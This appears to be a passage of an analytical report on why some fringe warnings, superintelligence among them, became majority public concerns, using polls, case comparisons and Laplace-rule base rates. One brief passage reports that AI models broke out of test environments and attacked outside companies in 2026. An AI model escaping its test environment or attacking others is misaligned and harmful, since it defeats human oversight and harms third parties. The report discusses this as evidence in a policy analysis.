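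Ipsos asked about products people already use. A Chinese user can be pleased with a translation app and still fear superintelligence, just as many American users do. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 63 percent of Americans who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Some Chinese experts share the fear, including Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, who both signed the extinction statement in 2023.

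## Which features separated the ideas that spread from those that did not

Most Americans say they worry about climate change and superintelligence when pollsters ask about them by name. Cryonics, space colonies and grey goo never drew nearly as much interest or concern. Nuclear winter is harder to classify because no poll in 1983 asked about it. Most Americans feared nuclear war at the time, and some of that fear may have been of the cold and famine that would follow. The table below therefore lists it as a probable success.

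The table scores the six ideas on nine features that might explain why some of them spread. The scores are judgements, and several could reasonably go the other way.

| Feature | Cryonics | Space colonies | Grey goo | Nuclear winter | Climate change | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger or hope | Hope | Hope | Danger | Danger | Danger, once a hope | Danger, once a hope |
| Harm to people who ignore it | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
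| Expert agreement before publicity | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Focusing event | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Link to an existing fear | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daily contact with the technology | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Familiar image from fiction | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Organised opposition | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
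| Clear remedy | No harm to remedy | No harm to remedy | Yes | Yes | Yes, but costly | Disputed |
| Became a majority concern | No | No | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |

### Testing the features

Every idea that spread described a danger to people who ignored it, and neither of the two hopeful ideas spread. Climate change and superintelligence both started as hopes and reached the public only after advocates presented them as threats. A threat to bystanders therefore seems almost necessary for an idea to spread, but it isn't enough, since grey goo would have killed everybody and hardly anyone worried about it.

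A focusing event is the only feature that matches the outcome in every column. The best evidence that such events matter is that reporters mostly ignored Hansen's warning until he repeated it in the hot, dry summer of 1988. But people tend to call an event "focusing" only after attention has followed it. Cryonics had dramatic events too, including the thawing of nine bodies in California and a dying girl's court case in Britain, but neither made it a public issue. Many Americans also worried about AI before it had a focusing event. In 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, 44 percent were already worried about intelligent machines.

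The match between focusing events and the ideas that spread also depends on the doubtful score for nuclear winter. If nuclear winter counts as a failure, focusing events no longer fit every case. Daily contact with the technology then fits them all, because most people burn fuel and many now use chatbots. But two other examples count against this explanation. Fear of nuclear war was widespread although few people had ever seen a warhead, and shoppers bought sunscreen and stain-resistant trousers made with nanotechnology without coming to fear it.

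The other features have clearer counterexamples. Specialists broadly agreed about global warming before the public took it up, but a majority of the public worried about superintelligence while AI researchers were still divided. Cryonics offers an escape from death, one of the most common fears, but that did not help it spread. Frozen sleepers and cities in space are among the oldest ideas in science fiction, but neither became a mass concern, whereas climate change did even though few films had dealt with it before 1988.

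Organised opposition may be a sign of an idea's success more than a cause of its failure. Oil and car companies formed a coalition against climate policy in 1989, the year after climate change reached the front pages. Space colonies stalled even though they met only mild opposition. A clear remedy doesn't predict whether an idea spreads either. Grey goo had a very cheap remedy, which was to design nanotechnology without free-roaming machines, while the remedy for climate change is very expensive.

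### The ozone hole

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar looked for an explanation by comparing climate change with the loss of the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and in spray cans of deodorant and hairspray, would drift up and destroy this ozone. CFCs are very stable near the ground, but ultraviolet light at high altitude breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy many ozone molecules.

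*The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes the dispute over CFCs in aerosol sprays. Molina and Rowland told a press conference that losing a tenth of the ozone could cause 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and they called for a boycott of aerosol sprays. Manufacturers paid for full-page advertisements that questioned the science, and a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents. But SC Johnson and a few other companies broke with the rest of the industry by selling sprays without CFCs and advertising the difference. Nearly every American company had switched by the time the government banned non-essential uses in 1978.

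Consumers did this in response to a fairly mild prediction. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Susan Solomon* (2023), Solomon, an atmospheric chemist, recalls that scientists then expected a change of a few percent in a hundred years.

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had dropped sharply every spring since at least 1981, and NASA's pictures made the loss look like a hole in the sky. Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and by 2017 its members had phased out 99 percent of the substances it controls. The hole still opens every year. It was unusually weak in 2025, according to WMO (2026), but ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reported a peak of 10.5 million square miles in September 2026. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to the weather and considered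 the long-term recovery on track.

Ungar's *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000) gives two reasons why ozone loss became a public concern. First, it came with "bridging metaphors", images from popular culture that helped people understand something unfamiliar. As Vice's *Finding the right metaphor for apocalypse* puts it, the ozone layer worked like the shields around the starship *Enterprise*, and everybody knew what happened when those failed. The New American's *Ozone hole again in the news but minus the alarmism*, which attacks Ungar's reasoning, quotes his contrast with global warming, that a shield should not have a hole in it but a greenhouse sounds "benign and essential". Second, ozone loss produced a "hot crisis", a sense of immediate and concrete risk that mattered in everyday life. Climate change had neither advantage and stayed in "public limbo".

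Solomon similarly argues in PBS's *How The Ozone Hole Can Help Us Communicate Climate Change* (2019) that the danger from the ozone hole was personal because it caused skin cancer, perceptible because people could see pictures of it, and practical to address.

Polls from the time fit this account loosely. Kasperson's *Climate Change, The Media, and Public Awareness* cites a Roper survey from the winter of 1987–88 in which 47 percent of Americans called destruction of the ozone layer very serious and 33 percent said the same of the greenhouse effect. The survey can't show whether the "hole" metaphor or the fear of cancer produced the gap. The metaphor can also explain at most part of the public's concern about ozone, because Americans had given up CFC sprays years before anyone discovered the ozone hole.

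Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* disputes that public concern mattered. In the same Roper survey, ozone depletion ranked 14th among 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water. Newspapers printed very little about it between 1977 and 1985. The chemical company DuPont patented a way to make a substitute for CFCs in 1980, and in 1988 the head of its CFC division saw "an opportunity for a billion-pound market".

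Substitutes and a few negotiators may well explain the 1987 treaty, but they don't explain very well why American shoppers had already abandoned most CFC spray cans, which gave companies a reason to look for alternatives. In 1975, consumers used the product daily, feared a disease linked to it, and had a remedy that cost them almost nothing. There had been no focusing event in the sky, so the one feature that matched the other six ideas does not match this seventh.

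Ungar (1995), in *Social Scares and Global Warming*, argued that the factors behind the ozone agreements were unlikely to carry over to climate change, and that large cuts in emissions might require extreme events that frightened people. "Limbo" was a fair description of the low salience of climate change in 2000, but not of how concerned people were when asked. In a Gallup poll that April, 72 percent of Americans said they worried about it at least a fair amount.

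A strong image can also mislead people. Meira Cartea reports in *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* that eight in ten Spaniards thought the ozone hole was the main physical cause of climate change, a belief that no scientific finding supports.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied what makes a danger feel large. For *Rating the Risks*, in the late 1970s, they asked students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a service club and experts on risk to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the others in proportion, so a rating of 200 meant 20 times as risky as the least risky item.

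The students and the League members rated nuclear power the riskiest item on the list, while the experts put it much lower. For the 25 items with technical estimates of yearly deaths, the experts' ratings followed the estimates closely and the lay groups' ratings only moderately. Part of the difference came from what people imagined could go wrong. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official safety study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths.

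The participants then rated the same items on nine characteristics, such as how familiar each risk was and whether people took it voluntarily. Nuclear power rated at or near the worst end on almost every characteristic. Slovic's team could predict the students' and League members' risk ratings almost perfectly from four factors: dread, the likelihood that a mishap would kill, and people's own guesses about deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one. None of the nine characteristics was related to the experts' risk ratings.

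Superintelligence would probably score much as nuclear power did in Slovic's study, because it is involuntary, unfamiliar, hard to control and possibly fatal to everyone. Grey goo would too, yet four in five Americans were not worried about nanotechnology. The likely reason is that Slovic's participants rated dangers from a printed list. The study shows how people judge a danger when prompted, but it doesn't show which dangers they think of without help. Similarly, in Hart's 2007 poll, most of the people who thought nanotechnology's risks would outweigh its benefits said so only after an interviewer had described the technology.

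In YouGov's 2023 survey, frequent users of AI tools were far more concerned about extinction than people who never used them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliar risks feel worse, as Slovic argued. It doesn't refute him, because the two groups may also differ in age or in how closely they follow the news.

### Publicity before technical work

Slovic and Ungar studied audiences, while Luke Muehlhauser, writing for Open Philanthropy, looked at how advocates treated other scientists. He wanted to know why cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had grown so slowly, and he chose his cases partly because they resembled the small field of AI risk research in 2016.

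Both groups had courted the public before doing much science, which annoyed chemists and cryobiologists. Some of these scientists wrongly suspected that the publicity had brought in large sums of money. Advocates also wrote dismissively about these neighbouring fields, where they might have found recruits and funding, and the established scientists then shut them out.

Muehlhauser stressed that he was unsure whether any of this had mattered, and said that doubts about whether the technologies would work might fully explain the slow growth.

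His other cases give the idea mixed support. Bioethics grew quickly in the 1970s with perhaps $10 million to $20 million from philanthropists and others. Its founders were mostly theologians and philosophers who took up questions that American doctors had neglected, so they met less resistance than cryonicists did. Neoliberalism, the movement to revive free-market economics, fits less well. Its leaders spent decades cultivating academics, which fits the idea, but *Reader's Digest* had already taken Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* to a mass audience in 1945, before Hayek founded the society that organised the movement. Muehlhauser thought the biggest reason for its success was probably that its policies suited large companies and rich people.

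Neoliberalism also shows that an idea can gain great influence without frightening anyone, as long as it has powerful beneficiaries. Space colonies have recently gained such beneficiaries in Bezos, Musk and the American government.

Muehlhauser's hypothesis explains public concern poorly, though he never claimed that it would explain it. O'Neill did the calculations, published them in a physics journal and kept the respect of other scientists, but his idea stalled. Sagan wrote about nuclear winter in a Sunday magazine weeks before the paper came out in *Science*, and millions of people heard about it. Writers on superintelligence also reached a popular audience early and annoyed AI researchers. They later persuaded Hinton and Bengio, while cryonicists never persuaded anyone of comparable standing in cryobiology. Quarrels with scientists in neighbouring fields can plausibly deprive a field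 of researchers and grants, but the general public seems hardly to notice the quarrels.

### Do fears of apocalypse expire?

Ben Landau-Taylor's 2026 Palladium essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* proposes a more general pattern. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if taken to its extreme, and their reasoning is usually sound given their assumptions. Some then tell a vivid story, with careful caveats, in which the disaster comes within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the story without the caveats. Many people believe this simplified version for 20 or 30 years, then lose interest when the disaster does not come, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

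Landau-Taylor dates the first popular fear of this kind to the years after the First World War. In the 1860s British intellectuals had worried that industrial civilisation would end when the coal ran out, but the public took no notice. In 1932 the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that aircraft would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Later fears included radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, nuclear winter and global warming. Landau-Taylor thinks AI is the latest, and that the two world wars left people ready to believe that humanity will destroy itself with its own machines.

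Landau-Taylor's essay contains no polls, and existing polls do not support a limit of 20 or 30 years on public concern. Climate change has been a public issue for 38 years, and the share of Americans who worry about it a great deal is close to its record high. Landau-Taylor believes that few people are as emotionally invested in it as they were in 2021. That could be true of activists, but nearly half of Americans told YouGov in February 2026 that they expected to live to see catastrophic effects. In 2025, 80 years after Hiroshima, 55 percent of those polled chose nuclear war as a likely cause of human extinction. Concern about nuclear winter did fade within about a decade, but Landau-Taylor himself attributes this mostly to the end of the Cold War and of the disarmament campaigns, not simply to people tiring of waiting.

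He also discusses fears that stayed small, including grey goo, engineered pandemics and disasters at particle accelerators. One of his explanations is that these fit less neatly into a story about industrial civilisation destroyed by its own hubris, but grey goo, in which machines escape from a laboratory and consume the world, seems to fit that story well. His other explanation, that the most competent activists chose different causes, is better. The best-known writer on grey goo wanted the technology built, and the main campaign group of the time cared more about nanoparticles.

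### Does the truth of an idea predict its spread?

Landau-Taylor says that each prediction deserves an evaluation on its own merits, separate from the pattern. His argument does bear on a different inference, from the popularity of a fear to its truth. The strength of that inference depends on how often true and false warnings spread:

odds after it spreads = odds before × (chance a true warning spreads / chance a false one does)

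Suppose someone gives a warning a 10 percent chance of being true. If true warnings spread one and a half times as often as false ones, hearing that this one has spread should raise that estimate to about 14 percent. If both kinds spread equally often, the estimate should stay at 10 percent.

The historical record suggests a ratio not far above one. Few people listened when Callendar claimed in 1938 that carbon dioxide warms the planet, though the claim was as true then as it was in 1988. Nuclear winter reached the public in under two years, while its central numbers were in dispute, as they still are. False alarms can also spread quickly. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptic's account, describes NASA's warning early that year that an ozone hole might open over the Northern Hemisphere. No northern hole opened, but *Time* put the story on its cover, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster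 ban on CFCs, and President Bush moved the deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995.

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked in *The Social Amplification of Risk* why risks that experts consider fairly minor often alarm the public. They answered that psychological, social and cultural processes can strengthen or weaken people's response to a hazard. The level of public worry is therefore weak evidence about whether superintelligence is dangerous, both now, when a majority worry, and in the decades when almost nobody did.

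Landau-Taylor's long list of failed prophecies looks like better evidence against the danger. People who take the danger seriously can answer that nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of extinction, so the list could hardly look different. But this answer doesn't cover smaller disasters. The mass starvation that Paul Ehrlich forecast for the 1970s would have left plenty of witnesses, and it did not happen.

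People prevented some of the predicted disasters, so a successful warning may look mistaken afterwards. Landau-Taylor counts CFCs, smog and acid rain among the problems that industry solved, and notes that most wealthy countries required cleaner technology in the 1970s. Public alarm helped bring about some of those changes, at least for spray cans. But prevention doesn't explain every failed prediction. On Landau-Taylor's account, food and metals became more abundant through the ordinary working of industry, without anyone having to heed the warnings of scarcity.

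The dispute over AI is mainly about timing. Landau-Taylor accepts that superhuman AI could be dangerous in principle, but objects to the leap from "possible" to "soon". He thinks the graphs and surveys reflect only a shared feeling among experts. He cites an argument by the forecasting researchers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock that predictions about events such as the arrival of superintelligence are not informative. But if nobody can forecast the date, his own judgement that the technology of 2026 "does not seem especially close" to destroying civilisation has no firmer basis than the forecasts he rejects. Yudkowsky refuses to give dates, so the passing of 20 or 30 years could not prove him wrong.

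AI also differs from grey goo in that the systems exist and people can observe what they do. In 2026, models broke out of test environments and attacked outside companies. Drexler never had evidence of this kind for grey goo. These incidents make loss of control more than a thought experiment, but they do not show that a system could escape permanently and kill everyone. Landau-Taylor can most reasonably demand a full argument for that step.

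## How strong a base rate these cases can give

A forecaster who knew only that superintelligence began as a fringe idea might start from how often earlier fringe ideas came to worry a majority. Two of the five historical ideas did, climate change and probably nuclear winter, which gives a base rate of 40 percent. But with so few cases, reclassifying one would change the rate to 20 or 60 percent. The calculations below are only illustrations, and they are most useful for showing how uncertain a base rate from five cases is.

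### Laplace's rule

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to estimate a probability from a handful of observations. If something has happened s times in n comparable cases, then

chance that it happens in the next case = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no cases, it gives 50 percent. After one success in one case, it gives 67 percent, where simple counting would give 100. Two successes in five cases give (2 + 1) / (5 + 2), or about 43 percent.

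Laplace assumed that there is a fixed underlying rate, p, and that every value of p is equally likely before anyone looks at the cases. Each success then has probability p and each failure has probability 1 − p, so after two successes and three failures the plausibility of any value of p is proportional to

p² × (1 − p)³

The average of this curve is 43 percent, but the middle 95 percent of it runs from about 12 to 78 percent. The record is therefore consistent with anything from one in eight to three in four fringe ideas coming to worry most people. Narrowing the range to ten points either side would take nearly a hundred cases.

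### Checking the counts

Only climate change is a secure success, because no poll in 1983 asked about nuclear winter. If nuclear winter doesn't count as a success, the total falls from two successes to one in five cases, and the estimate falls to 29 percent.

Climate change is also the only one of the five ideas that might have achieved lasting salience. If it counts, the estimate for that level is again 29 percent, with a range of 4 to 64 percent. On a strict test, none of the five counts, because so few Americans name climate change as the country's most important problem. The case that it has achieved lasting political pressure is stronger.

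| Level reached | Cases counted | Successes | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority awareness | All five | 3 (cryonics, climate change and probably space colonies) | 57% | 22–88% |
| Majority prompted concern | All five | 2 (climate change and probably nuclear winter) | 43% | 12–78% |
| Majority prompted concern | The three dangers | 2 (the same two) | 60% | 19–93% |
| Lasting political pressure | All five | 1 (climate change) | 29% | 4–64% |
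| Lasting salience, strictly judged | All five | 0 | 14% | 0–46% |

The estimates run from 14 to 60 percent, although every row uses the same historical record and only the level and the list of cases change. When all five ideas count, reclassifying one moves the estimate by 14 points. The ranges overlap so much that an underlying rate of 40 percent fits every row. They are also too narrow, because the formula treats each verdict as certain, including the one on nuclear winter.

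### How the choice of cases affects the rate

Cases chosen to include both successes and failures are a poor sample for estimating a base rate. A doctor who recruits 100 people with lung cancer and 100 without it can learn a lot about the link between smoking and the disease, but cannot use that sample to estimate how common lung cancer is.

The five ideas are also ones that people still remember. The Victorian worry about coal running out is a rare forgotten failure that somebody has recovered. If ten more such failures are missing from the list, the rule gives 3/17, or 18 percent, for majority concern. Nobody knows how many are missing, but ideas that frightened millions of people are easier to find than ideas that frightened a few dozen, so the omissions probably make the rate too high.

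Including hopes along with dangers lowers the rate. Cryonics and space colonies could hardly have produced prompted concern, and leaving them out raises the estimate from 43 to 60 percent. Doing this is reasonable if the forecaster decides to before seeing the results, but less convincing afterward, because dropping the kinds of case that failed will raise the rate. A forecaster in 1940 who left out hopes would also have left out global warming, which the people predicting it still welcomed.

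Laplace's rule also assumes that the cases are independent, but these were not. Drexler had worked for O'Neill, and nuclear winter helped prepare the public for global warming. According to Palladium, Paul Ehrlich, who had forecast mass starvation, became one of the chief organisers of the nuclear winter campaign. The philosopher Bertrand Russell helped found a British group that broke the law to protest against nuclear weapons, and Beard and Bronson (2023) find in *A Brief History of Existential Risk* that Extinction Rebellion's climate protesters still use his justification for doing so.

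Cases that tend to succeed or fail together carry less information than the same number of separate ones. If r is the correlation between any two of them, then

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between cases (r) is 0.25, a figure chosen only for illustration, five cases provide as much information as 2.5 independent ones. Ideas can also compete for activists, as when activists moved from climate change to nuclear weapons in the early 1980s. Nobody has measured whether this competition was stronger than the influences that made the cases succeed or fail together.

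### Rival reference classes

The estimate for superintelligence depends on which earlier ideas it is grouped with. Cryonics, space colonies and molecular nanotechnology all came from enthusiasts with a project to promote, and none became a majority concern. The rule gives the next idea of that kind a 20 percent chance of becoming one, with a range of 1 to 60 percent. Nuclear winter and climate change came from scientists who studied atmospheres. If both count as successes, the rule gives the next such idea a 75 percent chance, with a range of 29 to 99 percent. Superintelligence started among enthusiasts, some of whom wanted to build it, and later won the support of leading AI scientists. It fits partly into each group, so a forecaster could defend either 20 or 75 percent.

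Forecasters face this problem with ordinary political events. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* quotes an example from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever left, but a forecaster could have compared the case with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem arises for people who think of probabilities as degrees of belief as well as for those who think of them as frequencies.

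The essay argues that human extinction caused by AI is so unlike anything in the past that no reference class can give its probability. This objection is weaker against a forecast of public concern, because pollsters have watched the public take up or ignore many dangers. The essay's more general objection is that the choice of reference class ultimately depends on the analyst's intuition, and this applies to forecasts of public concern as well as extinction.

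*Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) distinguishes reference classes from analogies, which need fewer cases and a weaker resemblance. Kokotajlo thinks the good record of forecasts based on reference classes gives undeserved authority to much looser reasoning. By this standard the five ideas are an analogy, and giving the result as "43 percent" makes it seem more scientific than it is. A critic replied that looking at broad patterns had often improved their judgement, and disliked the advice to stop using the term "outside view". The two positions are compatible here, because the historical cases give a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure that the public will or will not make AI a lasting priority, but they cannot justify choosing 43 percent over 30.

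### A list written before the results were in

A better sample would start from a list of warnings written before anyone knew which would spread. The philosopher John Leslie made one in *The End of the World*, and Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996) prints it in full. Leslie separated seven "risks already well recognised", such as nuclear war and the greenhouse effect, from 16 natural and man-made risks that people often failed to recognise. The 16 are close to a list of fringe ideas in 1996. They include "disasters connected with computers", nanotechnology and the creation of a new big bang in a laboratory.

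Another suitable book is *Our final hour* by the astronomer Martin Rees (2003), which has chapters on terror, error and asteroid impacts. *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, The Independent's review of the British edition, mentions modified organisms, self-copying machines and super-intelligent robots.

Polls make it possible to try the method on seven of Leslie's 16. YouGov's April 2023 poll covered nine possible causes of human extinction, but did not ask people how concerned they were about a cause they had called impossible. YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025) asked Americans to choose up to three causes they thought most likely. A cause passes the test in the table below if at least half of adults were concerned about it.

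| Danger on Leslie's list | Evidence | Majority concern? |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 37% concerned (YouGov, 2023) | No |
| Annihilation by extraterrestrials | 25% concerned about an alien invasion (YouGov, 2023) | No |
| Nanotechnology | 80% not worried (North Carolina State University survey, 2004) | No |
| Unwillingness to rear children | 31% concerned about a global inability to have children (YouGov, 2023) | Probably not |
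| Volcanic eruptions | 15% chose a volcano or tsunami as a likely cause (YouGov, 2025) | Probably not |
| A new big bang in a laboratory | Not among the nine causes, a list drawn partly from the public's own suggestions (YouGov, 2023) | Probably not |
| Genetic engineering, including engineered pandemics | 53% concerned about a pandemic of any origin (YouGov, 2023) | Unclear |

None of the six ideas other than genetic engineering succeeded. If genetic engineering is left out, the rule gives 13 percent, with a range of 0 to 41. If it counts as a success, the rule gives 22 percent, with a range of 3 to 53. Both estimates are well below the 43 percent from the five remembered ideas, as one would expect if people remember successes more easily than failures.

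Fewer people in the poll worried about asteroids than about AI, even though asteroids are an unusually well-measured threat to human survival. As the essay on AI risk probabilities explains, scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from the thousands of small impacts they have observed.

The trial also shows how much a verdict can depend on the question. In January 2022, 57 percent of British adults told YouGov that their government should have contingency plans for asteroid strikes, and 61 percent said the same about extreme seismic events. By that measure, two of the failures in the table would be successes. The date matters too. YouGov found that the share of Britons who considered nuclear war a likely cause of extinction rose from 43 to 61 percent within weeks, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Researchers would have to fix the question and the date before they looked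 at any results.

The result can depend on who codes the cases. Two earlier projects judged whether past alarms had been justified and reached nearly opposite conclusions. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green, 2011) started with 71 proposed analogies to the alarm about climate change, kept 26, and concluded that none of the alarming forecasts had been accurate. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner) examined 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four as false, including swine flu in the United States and the sweetener saccharin. It judged about a third of the 88 to be real risks and found the evidence on another third unsettled.

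Different definitions explain some of the contrast. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the supposed danger and scientists were later at least 67 percent confident that it did not exist. But some of Green's verdicts are hard to defend. His project coded warnings about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, as forecasts that had pointed in the wrong direction, although most experts think radon causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who had studied radon, disputed this verdict in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013). He also doubted that such a limited danger belonged in the same class as global warming.

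Neither project can show how often ideas spread. Green included only alarms that politicians and the media had already endorsed, so every case had spread before the counting began. An obvious safeguard for a study of public concern would be to have two people who disagree about AI code every case separately, then publish the cases they coded differently. Missing polls are harder to deal with. Engineered pandemics and laboratory accidents resemble AI more closely than asteroids do, but these polls had no questions that named either.

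### What the base rate still applies to

The estimates for majority concern would have been useful in 2014, but a majority of the public is now concerned about superintelligence. It is still unclear whether the issue will gain lasting salience or produce lasting political pressure.

A forecaster asking these questions now should leave out the ideas that never worried a majority, because superintelligence has already got further than they did. That leaves nuclear winter and climate change. One of them produced lasting political pressure of its own, so the rule gives a 50 percent chance of that, with a range of 9 to 91 percent. Neither passed the strict test for lasting salience, so the rule gives that a 25 percent chance, with a range of 1 to 71 percent. Both estimates are higher than those based on all five ideas, but they rest on only two cases, one of which is doubtful.

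New evidence about AI can greatly change an estimate that starts from so weak a base rate. At 25 percent, the odds of lasting salience are one to three. Suppose the share of Americans who name AI as the country's most important problem rises for a full year, and such a rise is three times as common before lasting salience as before a brief burst of attention. The odds then become even, and the estimate rises to 50 percent. If the share falls instead, and a fall is three times as common when attention does not last, the odds drop to one to nine and the estimate to 10 percent. The factor of three is a guess, but a forecaster can state it and argue for it.

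Laplace would probably have agreed that we should not rely on the count alone. He used his rule to calculate the chance that the Sun would rise the next day, given that it had risen every day for 5,000 years, then added that anyone who understood what regulates the days and seasons should be far more confident than the calculation allowed. Political scientists understand public attention much less well than astronomers understand sunrise, but new events did keep gun control and AIDS in the public eye. Whether AI keeps producing such events is therefore better evidence about its future salience than a count of two past cases.

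## Whether public concern can arrive before the decisive decisions

By January 2023, most Americans were telling pollsters they worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence, so concern has arrived before superintelligence. But few voters treat AI as a priority, and companies and governments may soon make decisive choices about advanced AI that would be very hard to reverse. Voters can influence those choices only if their concern leads to binding rules before they are made.

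### Four decisions that would be hard to reverse

| Decision | Who makes it | Already under way? |
|---|---|---|
| Handing AI research to AI systems | The heads of a few AI companies | Yes, by degrees |
| Letting powerful model weights out | A company that publishes them, or a thief | Yes, for models slightly behind the best |
| Building computing capacity that nobody can monitor | Companies, smugglers and national governments | Probably, on a scale nobody knows |
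| Fixing the rules in a law or treaty | Legislators, presidents and diplomats | Congress may start in early 2027 |

Handing AI research over to AI has no obvious date. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, suggests counting AI research as fully automated when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25 percent of its rate of progress. A company could reach that point by giving its models one task after another, without announcing a decision. To go back, it would have to give up most of its speed while its rivals kept theirs.

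Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Chinese companies already publish the weights of strong models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of them was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Weights could also be stolen, and voters might not know about the theft.

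Unmonitored computing capacity matters because any agreement to limit AI would depend on inspectors knowing where the large clusters of chips are. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

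A law is the easiest of the four to undo. Congress, for example, cut back its 2022 climate law within three years. But a weak federal law could be decisive if it stopped states from passing stricter ones while companies made the other decisions. Voters have more influence over laws than over the other three, and they have almost none over theft.

### From warning to concern, and from concern to law

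The table gives two delays for each danger. Mass concern here means that a majority of people say they are concerned when asked. No poll from 1975 is available for ozone, so shoppers' rejection of spray cans stands in for one.

| Danger | First credible warning to mass concern | Mass concern to binding policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | About 1 year (1974 to 1975) | 3 years to the American ban on most CFC sprays, 12 to the Montreal Protocol |
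| Nuclear winter | Under 2 years from the 1982 paper on smoke, 25 from the first published warning about dust | 4 years to the 1987 missile treaty, which was probably not a response to it |
| Climate change | 9 years from the 1979 report, about 30 from the first warnings | 9 years to Kyoto, 20 to Britain's climate act, 34 to the main American law |
| Grey goo | Never happened | None |
| Superintelligence | Under 9 years from Bostrom's book, about 20 from Yudkowsky's first warnings | Nearly 4 years so far |

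The second delay runs from 3 to 34 years. The 3-year delay makes the law look faster than it was, because nearly every American manufacturer had already stopped making CFC sprays. Profitable substitutes shortened the delay for both the ban and the treaty. Climate policy took longer because in 1988 nothing could replace fossil fuels cheaply, and Republicans and Democrats later split over the issue.

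AI resembles CFCs in that only a few companies make the most advanced products, so a government has few firms to regulate. But no company can sell a safe substitute for superintelligence, and a company that stopped developing superintelligence would give up what it expects to be its most valuable product.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and a California law of 2025 place duties on the developers of the largest models. Neither law bans building a superintelligence, and the US Congress has passed nothing comparable.

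### How fast AI is improving

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress with a "time horizon". Its researchers estimate how long skilled people need for each of a large set of tasks, then find the length of task that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours. If that continues,

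horizon after t months = 27 hours × 2^(t / 3.6)

This multiplies the horizon by about 10 in a year and 1,000 in three. By the presidential election of November 2028, models would complete tasks that take a person about 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. In three years, the time between the rejection of spray cans and the ban, the horizon would grow to about 14 years of work.

The doubling time seems fairly secure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that it changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were less certain. One kind of error could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at this doubling rate that is only about four months of progress.

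A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Most of the gains have come in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, Naam found that the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If real work were following the same trend, a gap of 33 times would put it about 18 months behind, but Naam found that the gap was widening, so the delay would be longer.

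### Is AI speeding up its own development?

A METR team spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the uncertainties.

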